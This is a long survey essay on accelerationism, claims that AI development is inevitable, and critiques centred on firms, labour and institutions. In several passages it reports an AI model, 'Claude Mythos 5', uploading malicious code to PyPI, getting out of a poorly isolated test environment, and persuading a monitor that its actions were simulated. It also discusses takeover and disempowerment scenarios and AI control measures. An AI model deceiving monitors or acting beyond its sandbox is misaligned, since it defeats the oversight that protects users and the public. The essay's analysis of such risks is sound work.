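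In Land's view, this circuit has no purpose except its own growth. It still runs on human work, but "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He sees AI as part of the same process. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona reports Land's long-held belief that "capitalism is AI". In 1993 Land described capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of human resources (quoted in *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a magazine profile). Taken literally, that requires an effect to come before its cause. A more modest version is that markets rewarded machines that need fewer people long before chatbots existed.

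Land thinks nobody can steer because decisions take time and acceleration leaves less and less of it. In his account, institutions stop working, and by the time the public starts to discuss the problem, it is too late to act. The Flash War story rests on a similar worry, but the shortage of time in that story lasts minutes, whereas Land expects it to last for the rest of history.

Land's forecast is close to that of the people critics call doomers. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect machines with no use for humanity to replace it. They think this would be the worst thing that could happen, whereas Lê says accelerationism began with "one man's ecstatic philosophy of human extinction", so readers often take Land for a doomer who welcomes the outcome. Land would dispute the label. He told Sobchak (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*) that optimism and pessimism don't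 apply here, and that "You can't command the process, but you can move with it." He also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the cause. They blame a particular way of building AI, which governments could ban, while Land blames a centuries-old process that no ban could stop.

Part of Land's case is true only by definition. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing accelerationism that would keep the technology and drop capitalism. Land replied that anything able to sustain acceleration is necessarily capital, so no socialist or regulated economy could count as a counterexample, however fast its technology advanced. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's idea of capital, also finds contradictions in that idea that give reason to doubt capital has become independent of people.

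Positive feedback doesn't have to run away. Land compares modernity to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion sets off a larger one. A nuclear reactor also uses a chain reaction, but its operators insert control rods so that each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. Small changes in the strength of a loop make a large difference over time. After ten rounds, growth that multiplies by 1.1 each round is 2.6 times its original size, while growth that multiplies by 0.9 has shrunk to about a third. Taxes, wages and laws all change how much of one year's profit goes into the next year's machines. Land could answer that governments now act too slowly to adjust them, but that is an empirical claim that evidence could disprove.

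### The argument from thermodynamics

Effective accelerationists borrowed from Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence and grounded it in physics. Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, set this out with bayeslord in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", an essay setting out effective accelerationism, starts with the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy. From this it concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to do work). On this view, life does this well, and intelligent life does it better because it can find new sources of energy. Companies and states are larger organisms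 made of people, and capitalism directs resources to those that use them best. Regulators get in the way because they work with crude models of a chaotic system and suppress the variety that lets it adapt. The essay concludes that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe", even if intelligence eventually moves to something other than human bodies.

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result. If a process produces an amount of entropy σ, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, then

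probability of the process / probability of its reverse = e^σ.

When σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble. But the formula only compares a process with its reverse, not a fast-growing civilisation with a slow-growing one. England did compare different outcomes, but their relative likelihood also depends on how easily each can be reached and undone, so producing more entropy is not enough to make a future likely.

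The argument for variety has a similar gap. It relies on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the firms in an industry don't grow and the other half grow by 20% a year. Average growth is 10%. A year later the faster firms make up more of the industry, so the average is 10.9%. If every firm had grown by 10%, the average would have stayed at 10%. The theorem doesn't depend on why the faster firms grow, and on Alexander's polluted lake the fittest fish farmer is the one who switches off his filter.

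Even if the physics were entirely correct, it would not show that people should help the process along. A reader illustrated this in a comment below the notes with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle and still be a terrible doctor. A description of what happens does not by itself establish what ought to happen, a point philosophers usually trace to David Hume. A forest fire also turns stored energy into entropy much faster than a forest does, but nobody concludes from this that we should burn forests.

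An e/acc supporter could stop appealing to the universe's will and say that more intelligence is better, whether or not it is human. That view is coherent, but it rests entirely on a value judgement, with no support from thermodynamics. To reassure readers, the notes say that unconscious machines would lose out to conscious ones, but the only support they give is the assumption that consciousness comes with greater intelligence.

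The accelerationists' best point is that regulators, like everyone else, cannot predict in detail what a rule will do to a whole economy. But people can often prevent a disaster without such a prediction. The five-second trading pause in the 2010 flash crash worked even though the exchange's computers had no model of why prices were falling.

### Andreessen's market and the cost of delay

Andreessen lists Land among the "patron saints" of his thinking but reaches the opposite conclusion about people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that the techno-capital machine "serves us" (quoted by Lê). He expects an upward spiral with no natural end, because competition rewards whoever solves other people's problems and the profits pay for more technology. He also calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, which would make little sense if nobody's choices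 affected it.

Markets have served people well partly because people had money to spend and labour to sell. If AI takes over the work, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, markets could keep serving their customers while most people stopped being customers. Andreessen's argument depends on most people remaining customers.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* bases the humanitarian case for speed on the benefits to billions of people alive today, especially faster medical progress. This case doesn't depend on markets producing especially wise outcomes. The paper also objects that critics of AI appeal to effects over billions of years, which hardly anybody considers when making other decisions.

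But the case for caution doesn't depend on counting people in the distant future either. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 30 million more deaths, or roughly 0.4% of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the danger near zero should therefore want to go faster, while someone who accepts Carlsmith's 10% should favour the delay if a year of safety work could remove more than about a twenty-fifth of that risk.

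### The stream and the ship captain

In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the fullest recent argument that nobody can steer. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain who picks a destination. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival at the bottom.

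The argument that no one can steer technology begins with how inventions depend on one another. Nobody could make a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Once the necessary pieces exist, somebody usually puts them together quickly, and often several people do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in spring 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

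Societies that had never met also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years. It had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, money, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

They accept that people sometimes hold a technology back, but think this works only when a substitute is nearly as good. The United States could do without more nuclear power because it had coal and gas. Countries that wanted the military power of nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several built them despite international opposition. A single generation's restraint on human cloning is weak evidence against this view, because cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage.

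AI, by contrast, could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, and a country that refused it would soon fall behind. AI that only assists people would not be enough, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room. A factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once. They argue that full automation is therefore inevitable and, separately, that it is desirable, because it would bring abundance and medical cures that let billions of people live much longer.

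Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors matter less than schoolbooks suggest. By the one-agent test, removing Bell would still have left the world with Gray's telephone. But simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about what people could do together. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of making some invention this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and removing a team lowers it only to 87%. A rule that cut each team's chance to 2% would lower the chance of any success to 18%. The history of aluminium can't show whether such a rule would have worked, because nobody tried to impose one. The historical record also leaves out inventions that people could have made but didn't.

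Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the argument treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. He agrees that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent now but thinks it is becoming one, and a civilisation that could form intentions could choose its technologies. Other critics point to individuals such as Stanislav Petrov, whose judgement in 1983 may have changed history. *Human agency at stake* warns that this reply overcorrects by making history depend on the will of a few important people. Petrov's case shows that one person can matter in a crisis, but steering a technology for decades takes treaties, budgets and inspectors.

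### Technologies that people held back or redirected

The historical record is more mixed than a stream running downhill.

| Technology | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | In the 1990s the US government restricted exports and promoted a chip with official access | The policy collapsed within five years |
| Nuclear weapons | Most countries promised not to build them and accepted inspections | Nine countries have them; in 1963 President Kennedy feared there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
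| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them, without inspections | Most countries complied, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it | Nobody has confirmed a case, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 |
| Solar power | Governments subsidised it for decades while it was too expensive to compete | It became one of the cheapest sources of electricity |

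Encryption fits the Mechanize argument best, because anyone could copy the software and nobody could tell who had done so. The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. The great powers all have them, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but dozens of countries that could have built them did not, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Some of those countries had American protection instead. If that counts as a substitute, governments can sometimes create substitutes by making alliances.

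Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, makes this reply about energy in *Technocalvinism*, named after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. He points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, until governments and investors created one by supporting renewable energy before it could pay for itself. (Drago says renewables are close to half of world electricity production, but that is nearer their share of generating capacity; they produce about a third of the electricity.) So a technology may lack a substitute only because people haven't paid to develop one.

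MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives a smaller example. Household refrigerators could have burned gas, but they run on electric motors because the electricity industry influenced consumers decades ago, not because gas refrigerators were bound to fail.

Drago also tests the claim about separate civilisations. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull them, but Drago notes that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Maya built raised roads, one of them over 60 miles long and nearly straight. The Inca had llamas but used them as pack animals instead of harnessing them. These examples don't refute the view that useful technologies spread eventually, since Mexico has many cars today. But the cars arrived after a conquest, which is a good reason to care about how a society comes to adopt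 a technology, as well as whether it eventually does.

Drago's most serious criticism is that nothing could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. If people give up a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say either that it offered no decisive advantage or that people will adopt it later. The criticism is fair to the essay as written. A better version would specify in advance how large an advantage makes restraint impossible, and within how many years people would adopt the technology.

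### Why competition can look like fate

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, whose later article with Remco Zwetsloot introduced the structural perspective, offered a way to reconcile these cases. He argued that writers who stress human choice and writers who stress technology's own momentum can both be right, at different scales. Someone studying a single laboratory over five years will see people arguing, choosing and changing their minds, while someone studying all the world's states over five centuries will see most of them ending up with similar armies and factories.

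Dafoe's explanation, which he called military–economic adaptationism, is that societies compete militarily and economically. A society can reject a useful technology until a rival uses it to conquer or outproduce that society. Over long periods, such rivals tend to appear, and societies then adapt or lose their independence.

Japan illustrates both halves of the idea. In the 1630s its rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad and cut off most foreign trade. Japan was at peace for two centuries, and its weapons changed little. In 1853 American steam warships arrived, and Japan's defences could not match them. Within a few decades a new government had built railways, arsenals and a modern navy.

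This account supports much of Barnett and colleagues' argument, because competition over AI is intense and a large lead might take years instead of centuries to matter. But it makes the inevitability depend on competition between states, which isn't fixed like the shape of a valley. That competition has varied in strength, and agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty have limited it for a time. If competition pushes everyone towards the same technology, people can steer by reducing it or changing what it rewards.

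It also lets people choose the speed, as Barnett and colleagues concede when they say that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. Most advocates of AI safety ask for delay. A decade's delay might be enough to learn how to align an AI system, even if someone eventually builds the same system.

### Choosing a direction

Drago thinks companies could build AI that makes workers more productive, and that millions of people would buy it to keep their jobs. He proposes personal AI systems loyal to one user, cheap models that small firms can run on their own computers, and tools that are superhuman at one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. He has an interest in this, since his company, Workshop Labs, works on personal AI. Some of his evidence is also out of date. In 2025 he could point to AI agents that struggled with simple tasks, but by 2026 Claude models were working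 alone for many hours at a time. He admits that if too many people lose their incomes first, the market for such tools could disappear.

Drago is more persuasive on responsibility. Mechanize's essay ends by advertising for software engineers, and he remarks that nobody needs to recruit for the inevitable. Barnett and colleagues can reply that, in their view, people can hasten full automation. But then they are choosing its speed and have to defend that choice by its effects. Earlier in 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The founders expect investments and government payments to support people instead. They may be right, but that depends on political decisions that somebody will have to steer.

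In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin shares the accelerationists' optimism about technology but not their fatalism. He argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit will not automatically lead to the right direction. He proposes favouring technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, over those that help them attack or dominate others. He calls this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Nielsen credits him with combining ideas that people usually treat as opposed, instead of simply telling everyone to stop or to go faster.

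Better defence could make a large difference. Suppose an attacker can try ten independent ways into a hospital's computers. If the defences stop each one 90% of the time, the chance that they stop all ten is 35%. If they stop each one 99% of the time, it is 90%. But defence can be hard to tell from attack. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and research on vaccines can reveal how to make a virus more dangerous. Someone also has to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people, such as clean air in a crowded station. And better defence would do little about the gradual loss of influence, which involves no attacker.

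### Accelerationists in 2026

Accelerationism has lost much of its following among philosophers and artists. Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the name, thinks the left-wing version has faded while the right-wing one survives among violent extremists and in effective accelerationism, or e/acc (Noys 2025, in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*). Accelerationism had its greatest success in American politics after the 2024 election. Lê writes that technology industry figures aligned with e/acc supported Donald Trump, who then announced Stargate, a project to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029.

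The 2026 midterm elections went much worse. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants one light federal law to replace state rules on AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave the same amount. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that the network picked three competitive general-election races and lost all three. The most expensive loss was in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that such groups were changing tactics even before the vote because both parties' voters had turned against the industry.

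Three losses are weak evidence about what voters think of accelerationism. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so the network's Republicans might have lost anyway. Groups that favour regulation or oppose the industry also spent more, $44.4 million against $27.9 million. Some of those groups campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but Gage cautions that the effect of their spending is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. The local results are harder to explain by party. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. A single vote changes little because a company turned away by one county can build in the next, but 40 such votes start to affect where companies can build and at what cost.

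The spending suggests that accelerationists believe people can steer AI. A donor who thought nobody could would have no reason to pay $25 million to keep state legislatures from trying. In practice, the movement's politics rest on the claim that people shouldn't steer AI. The claim that they can't serves a different purpose, which critics such as Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, connect with what companies tell their investors.

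Some people sympathetic to acceleration now want to slow AI development so that it progresses faster in the long run. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could bring years of restrictions, as accidents did for nuclear power, so a developer who wants the most progress by 2040 might accept less in 2027.

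## Critiques that put firms, labour and institutions first

Some critics argue that companies, employers and governments decide what AI does and who gains from it. People who fear an AI takeover and people who want to speed AI up both tend to write about AI as something that acts by itself, which these critics consider a mistake because it draws attention away from those decisions.

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto from each of these three camps. They took the takeover text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and the critics' text from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They compared the future each text describes, whose interests and values it puts first, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much it presents as still within people's power to change.

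| Text | Who has power, or will have it | Who should steer | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* | In the end, the AI systems themselves | Governments acting together, with a global "off switch" | Human extinction |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Entrepreneurs and others who build things | Free markets | Stagnation |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | Elites who control research and its funding | Marginalised communities | AI deepens existing inequality |

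Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred solution. This stretches the word, since someone who says a house will burn down unless the fire brigade comes isn't a fatalist. Mechanize's founders, by contrast, think the outcome is fixed and offer no way to change it. Oldenburg and Papyshev's more useful finding is that each text allows only one remedy.

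Three texts are also a small sample, and one would expect a manifesto to present an all-or-nothing choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their comparison a snapshot and did not study how such ideas reach governments. They are a little inconsistent in saying both that the critics' work suggests regulation is futile and that it informed the European Union's AI Act.

### The companies behind the word "AI"

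Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in 2021, after she left Google in a dispute over a research paper. She, the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher Émile Torres object to descriptions that hold AI responsible for what companies do with it. Suppose a health insurer's software scores claims from 0 to 100, and the insurer rejects everything below 60. A manager chose the software and the cutoff and could change either, even if a customer is told that "the AI" rejected her claim.

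In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that the harms of "so-called AI" come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They thought the letter's warnings about powerful digital minds drew attention away from companies that were exploiting workers and gathering power. They wanted rules that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate.

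TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Gebru and Torres trace back to twentieth-century eugenics in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that these movements inspired the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that its builders use the language of safety to avoid accountability. The history can't show whether AGI is dangerous, since a true belief can have ugly origins. Their stronger argument is that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose for engineers to test it against, as a translation program does. Yudkowsky and Soares also think nobody can adequately test a superintelligence in advance, so the two sides agree that companies shouldn't build one, though they disagree about nearly everything else.

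Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the objection to the term "artificial intelligence", which she writes was a marketing term from the start, when John McCarthy used it in a 1955 funding proposal to tie together unrelated research. She thinks it still lumps together separate, purpose-built systems for tasks such as predicting protein shapes, playing chess and matching photographs of faces, and so creates the illusion of one flexible mind. That criticism is fair for many older systems but much less so for the leading language models, since a single one can now translate a letter, write software and work on open problems in mathematics.

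The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the argument about terminology. Anthropic's decisions and mistakes explain why Claude Mythos 5 existed and could reach the internet, but nobody at Anthropic decided that it should upload malicious code to PyPI. Explaining why it did so, or predicting what a similar model would do, also requires studying the model.

### Models as markets and bureaucracies

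*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also rejects the picture of AI as an agent. It argues instead that a large model resembles a market, a bureaucracy or a printing press, because it lets people use information that other people have produced.

A price compresses a lot of information about who wants something and how hard it is to make. A shopper can respond to the price of coffee without knowing anything about the harvest in Brazil. Large models do something similar for text and images. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and on the ratings of workers who helped train the model.

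These summaries are useful partly because they leave things out, but the omissions also make them risky. Before 2008, central banks managed the economy using a few important figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis began. Large models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, so relying on them could make culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues also see the opposite possibility, in which people use several models with different perspectives to find ideas no single person would have noticed.

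Writers and publishers need each other, but each would like to pay the other as little as possible. When a few companies own the AI models, they can keep more of the gains for themselves. Earlier technologies produced similar conflicts. People inside and outside the industries had to work for libel laws, peer review and deposit insurance, which eventually limited some of the damage.

Part of this account is out of date. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger wouldn't change this. They allowed that future systems might be more like agents, but treated those systems as a separate subject. Developers have since trained models to plan and carry out tasks that take many hours, as Mythos 5 did in its cybersecurity exercise.

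The comparison with markets still holds, but it isn't especially reassuring. Markets and bureaucracies are the classic examples of human creations that produce results nobody wants, and Critch's Production Web is a market. If large models are a new kind of market or bureaucracy, people could lose control of them even if no model seeks power.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic about control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a better model changes little until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work.

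Their main example is the electric factory. Owners at first replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained very little. The large gains came some 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, once factories had changed their layouts, training and management to suit production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One American company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet diagnosed it.

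Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change the world. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they would rather stop capable systems from gaining power than rely on powerful systems having the right goals. Engineers can give a system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, audit it, and add circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. This kind of supervision would make up a growing share of human work.

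Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI system takes. They expect that person to become a rubber stamp, or the company to lose to a rival with a less safe system. The same competitive pressure drives Critch's Production Web, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is weaker than Critch does, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes and regulators can deal with the remaining cases. They point out that Waymo, which has been cautious with its self-driving cars, leads the industry, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and was due to close.

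Those companies faced a clear penalty because car crashes are easy to see. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, since a recommendation algorithm's effects on people are hard to show and regulators have been slow to act. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and with it much of what worries people about coups and flash wars.

### How the argument looks in late 2026

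The Claude incidents support part of this account. A properly isolated test environment would have kept the models out of real systems, whatever their goals were. But the incidents also suggest that controlling AI without aligning it is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor claimed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), where they wrote that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The isolation failed because of an ordinary mistake, and a monitoring system accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. The essay also argued that a system without common sense would fail in less important work before anyone trusted it with more important work, yet Mythos 5's tests before release gave no warning of how reckless it could be.

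In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan presented better evidence for slow adoption. His team measured AI agents released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always complete the same seven tasks out of ten, and a company can safely give it those seven. Or it might fail at random on any task, and then its chance of completing the same job correctly five days in a row is only about 17%. Most benchmarks don't distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

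His evidence about jobs is less consistent. The 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in the later lecture he said that employment among human translators had stayed roughly stable, even though AI had nearly matched them almost a decade earlier.

Narayanan also said that AI seemed "nowhere close" to the kind of scientific creativity that finds surprising links between unrelated fields. That already looked too strong, because the same month *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that AI had solved another long-standing problem, the Jacobian conjecture. Narayanan could reply that mathematics suits AI unusually well because people can check the answers, and he had allowed for exceptions in narrow fields. AI has done worse at research with less definite answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's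 *At a glance* recommends a 2026 essay arguing that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had given agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed or narrowed some of their claims. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they note that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. They have also said they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself without human researchers. Even then, they expect clinical trials, factories and regulations to slow its effects. Carlsmith lists similar obstacles but thinks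 AI might overcome them, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much an AI system could achieve before running into them.

Critics also question the word "normal". *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects could be unprecedented even if they arrive gradually at first. That is true, and Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples can't rule it out, because no earlier general-purpose technology could do research or plan.

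In the July lecture, Narayanan called a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. On this point he is closer to *Gradual Disempowerment* than to its opponents. Kulveit would agree that alignment isn't enough, but he thinks competition will make such companies hard to refuse, while Narayanan thinks laws and politics can keep them from taking over.

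### Whether a company is an agent or part of a structure

Some of these critiques are structural. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk still depends largely on attackers, while their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They think the resulting harms would be very serious but probably not existential. Farrell and colleagues likewise describe a conflict between producers and distributors of information, which would continue under different owners. Gebru and Bender more often name the companies, which replace the AI as the controlling agents in their account.

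The one-agent test shows when that makes a difference. Suppose ten companies of equal size each pay people $2 an hour to label disturbing images for training data. If one company doubles its rate, average pay rises only to $2.20, and the company may lose business to the other nine. A legal minimum of $4 would double everybody's pay. All ten companies are responsible for how they treat these workers, but the low pay is mostly structural. If one company employed 80% of the workers, it could raise average pay to $3.60 by doubling its own rate. Blaming particular firms and their owners therefore becomes more accurate as the industry becomes more concentrated.

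### The charge that extinction talk is a distraction

These critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Farrell and colleagues make the same complaint about predictions of superintelligent agents. Alex Hanna and Bender add that such warnings suit technology companies, presumably because they make the companies' products sound impressive.

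In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

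| What the existential headlines changed | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (5-point scale) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (5-point scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (10-point scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (10-point scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction warnings distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in the second experiment, and the drop was on the edge of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose figures imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4. A small distraction is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely. In every group of the third experiment, people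 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites these experiments and concludes that the distraction claim isn't true. That conclusion is too strong, because participants read a handful of headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards. The critics are at least as concerned about journalists, research funders and governments, whose time and money are limited. A regulator can hire 20 extra people to study loss of control without taking anything from work on discrimination. But if it reassigns 20 people who were working on discrimination, the critics are right, and a survey of the public wouldn't detect it. Britain's AI Security Institute studies both kinds of risk, which shows that one organisation can do both, but not how other governments divide their budgets.

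Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who fear an AI takeover have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

The suspicion about companies' motives is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the warnings are true. It also applies to only part of the industry. Andreessen, for example, dismisses the danger and has spent millions of dollars opposing state regulation of AI.

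### Causes that present and future harms share

Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate about these risks shouldn't be "either-or". One reason is that the same conditions can produce both kinds of harm. Commercial pressure affected both Uber's test programme and Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release, and outsiders had little chance to check either beforehand. A regulator with the staff and legal power to inspect such products could look for both biased results and signs of an unintended goal. Disclosing training data, as Gebru and Bender want, could also help an auditor search for a hidden loyalty.

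Concentrated ownership is another shared cause. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI agent that runs almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. A careless company normally goes out of business, but this one might do irreparable damage first. They regard the company's size as a bigger problem than the accident. That size would also let it underpay its data labellers now and give its executives a better chance of seizing power later.

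The overlap has limits. Most of the software that predicts who will commit a crime or file an insurance claim uses decades-old statistical methods, so making it fairer would do almost nothing to prevent a takeover. And a company could pay its workers well, publish its training data and still build a system with a goal nobody intended.

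## Whether risk analysis needs a controlling agent

Gebru and Bender say companies control AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to take control, and Critch thinks a dangerous process can run with nobody in control. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what it takes to explain them. Some philosophers and social scientists hold that only agents act, so a structural explanation is incomplete until it includes what each person did and why. Others think that structures explain outcomes that would have been the same with different people, or that some structures are themselves agents.

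A hypothetical haulage company makes these views easier to compare. In 2027 it has 300 managers. Its finance director, Maria, buys AI software to set prices, because a rival quotes a price in seconds while her staff take a day. The software does well, so she lets it plan routes, then hire drivers and negotiate with suppliers. By 2032 the company has no managers. Its directors can't follow most of its decisions and couldn't run it without the software. How did the directors lose control?

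### Explaining events through what people do

Methodological individualism is the view that social scientists should explain social events through individuals' actions, and those actions through what the individuals believed and wanted. Max Weber gave the classic statement in 1922. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber accepted everyday talk of companies making plans but thought sociologists must treat a company as the result of particular people's acts. He argued that we can understand a person's actions in a way that we can never understand a natural event.

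In the 1980s the social theorist Jon Elster used this doctrine to criticize his fellow Marxists. Some of them explained unemployment by saying that it benefits employers by keeping wages down. In a 1982 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elster objected that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". They also ignore what each employer stands to gain. Suppose there are 100 employers, and one of them could earn an extra $50 a day by hiring another worker. Hiring her would raise wages slightly, costing every employer $2 a day. The firm that hires her would gain $48 a day, and the other 99 would lose $198 between them. Employers as a group would be better off if she stayed unemployed, but that firm has no reason not to hire her.

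Elster's question also exposes a gap in the haulage story. A rival's fast quotes gave the company a reason to automate, but its 300 managers had a strong reason to resist. An individualist would want to know who overruled them, and whether Maria had a bonus for cutting costs. If managers can usually block such software, companies will automate much more slowly than competition alone would suggest.

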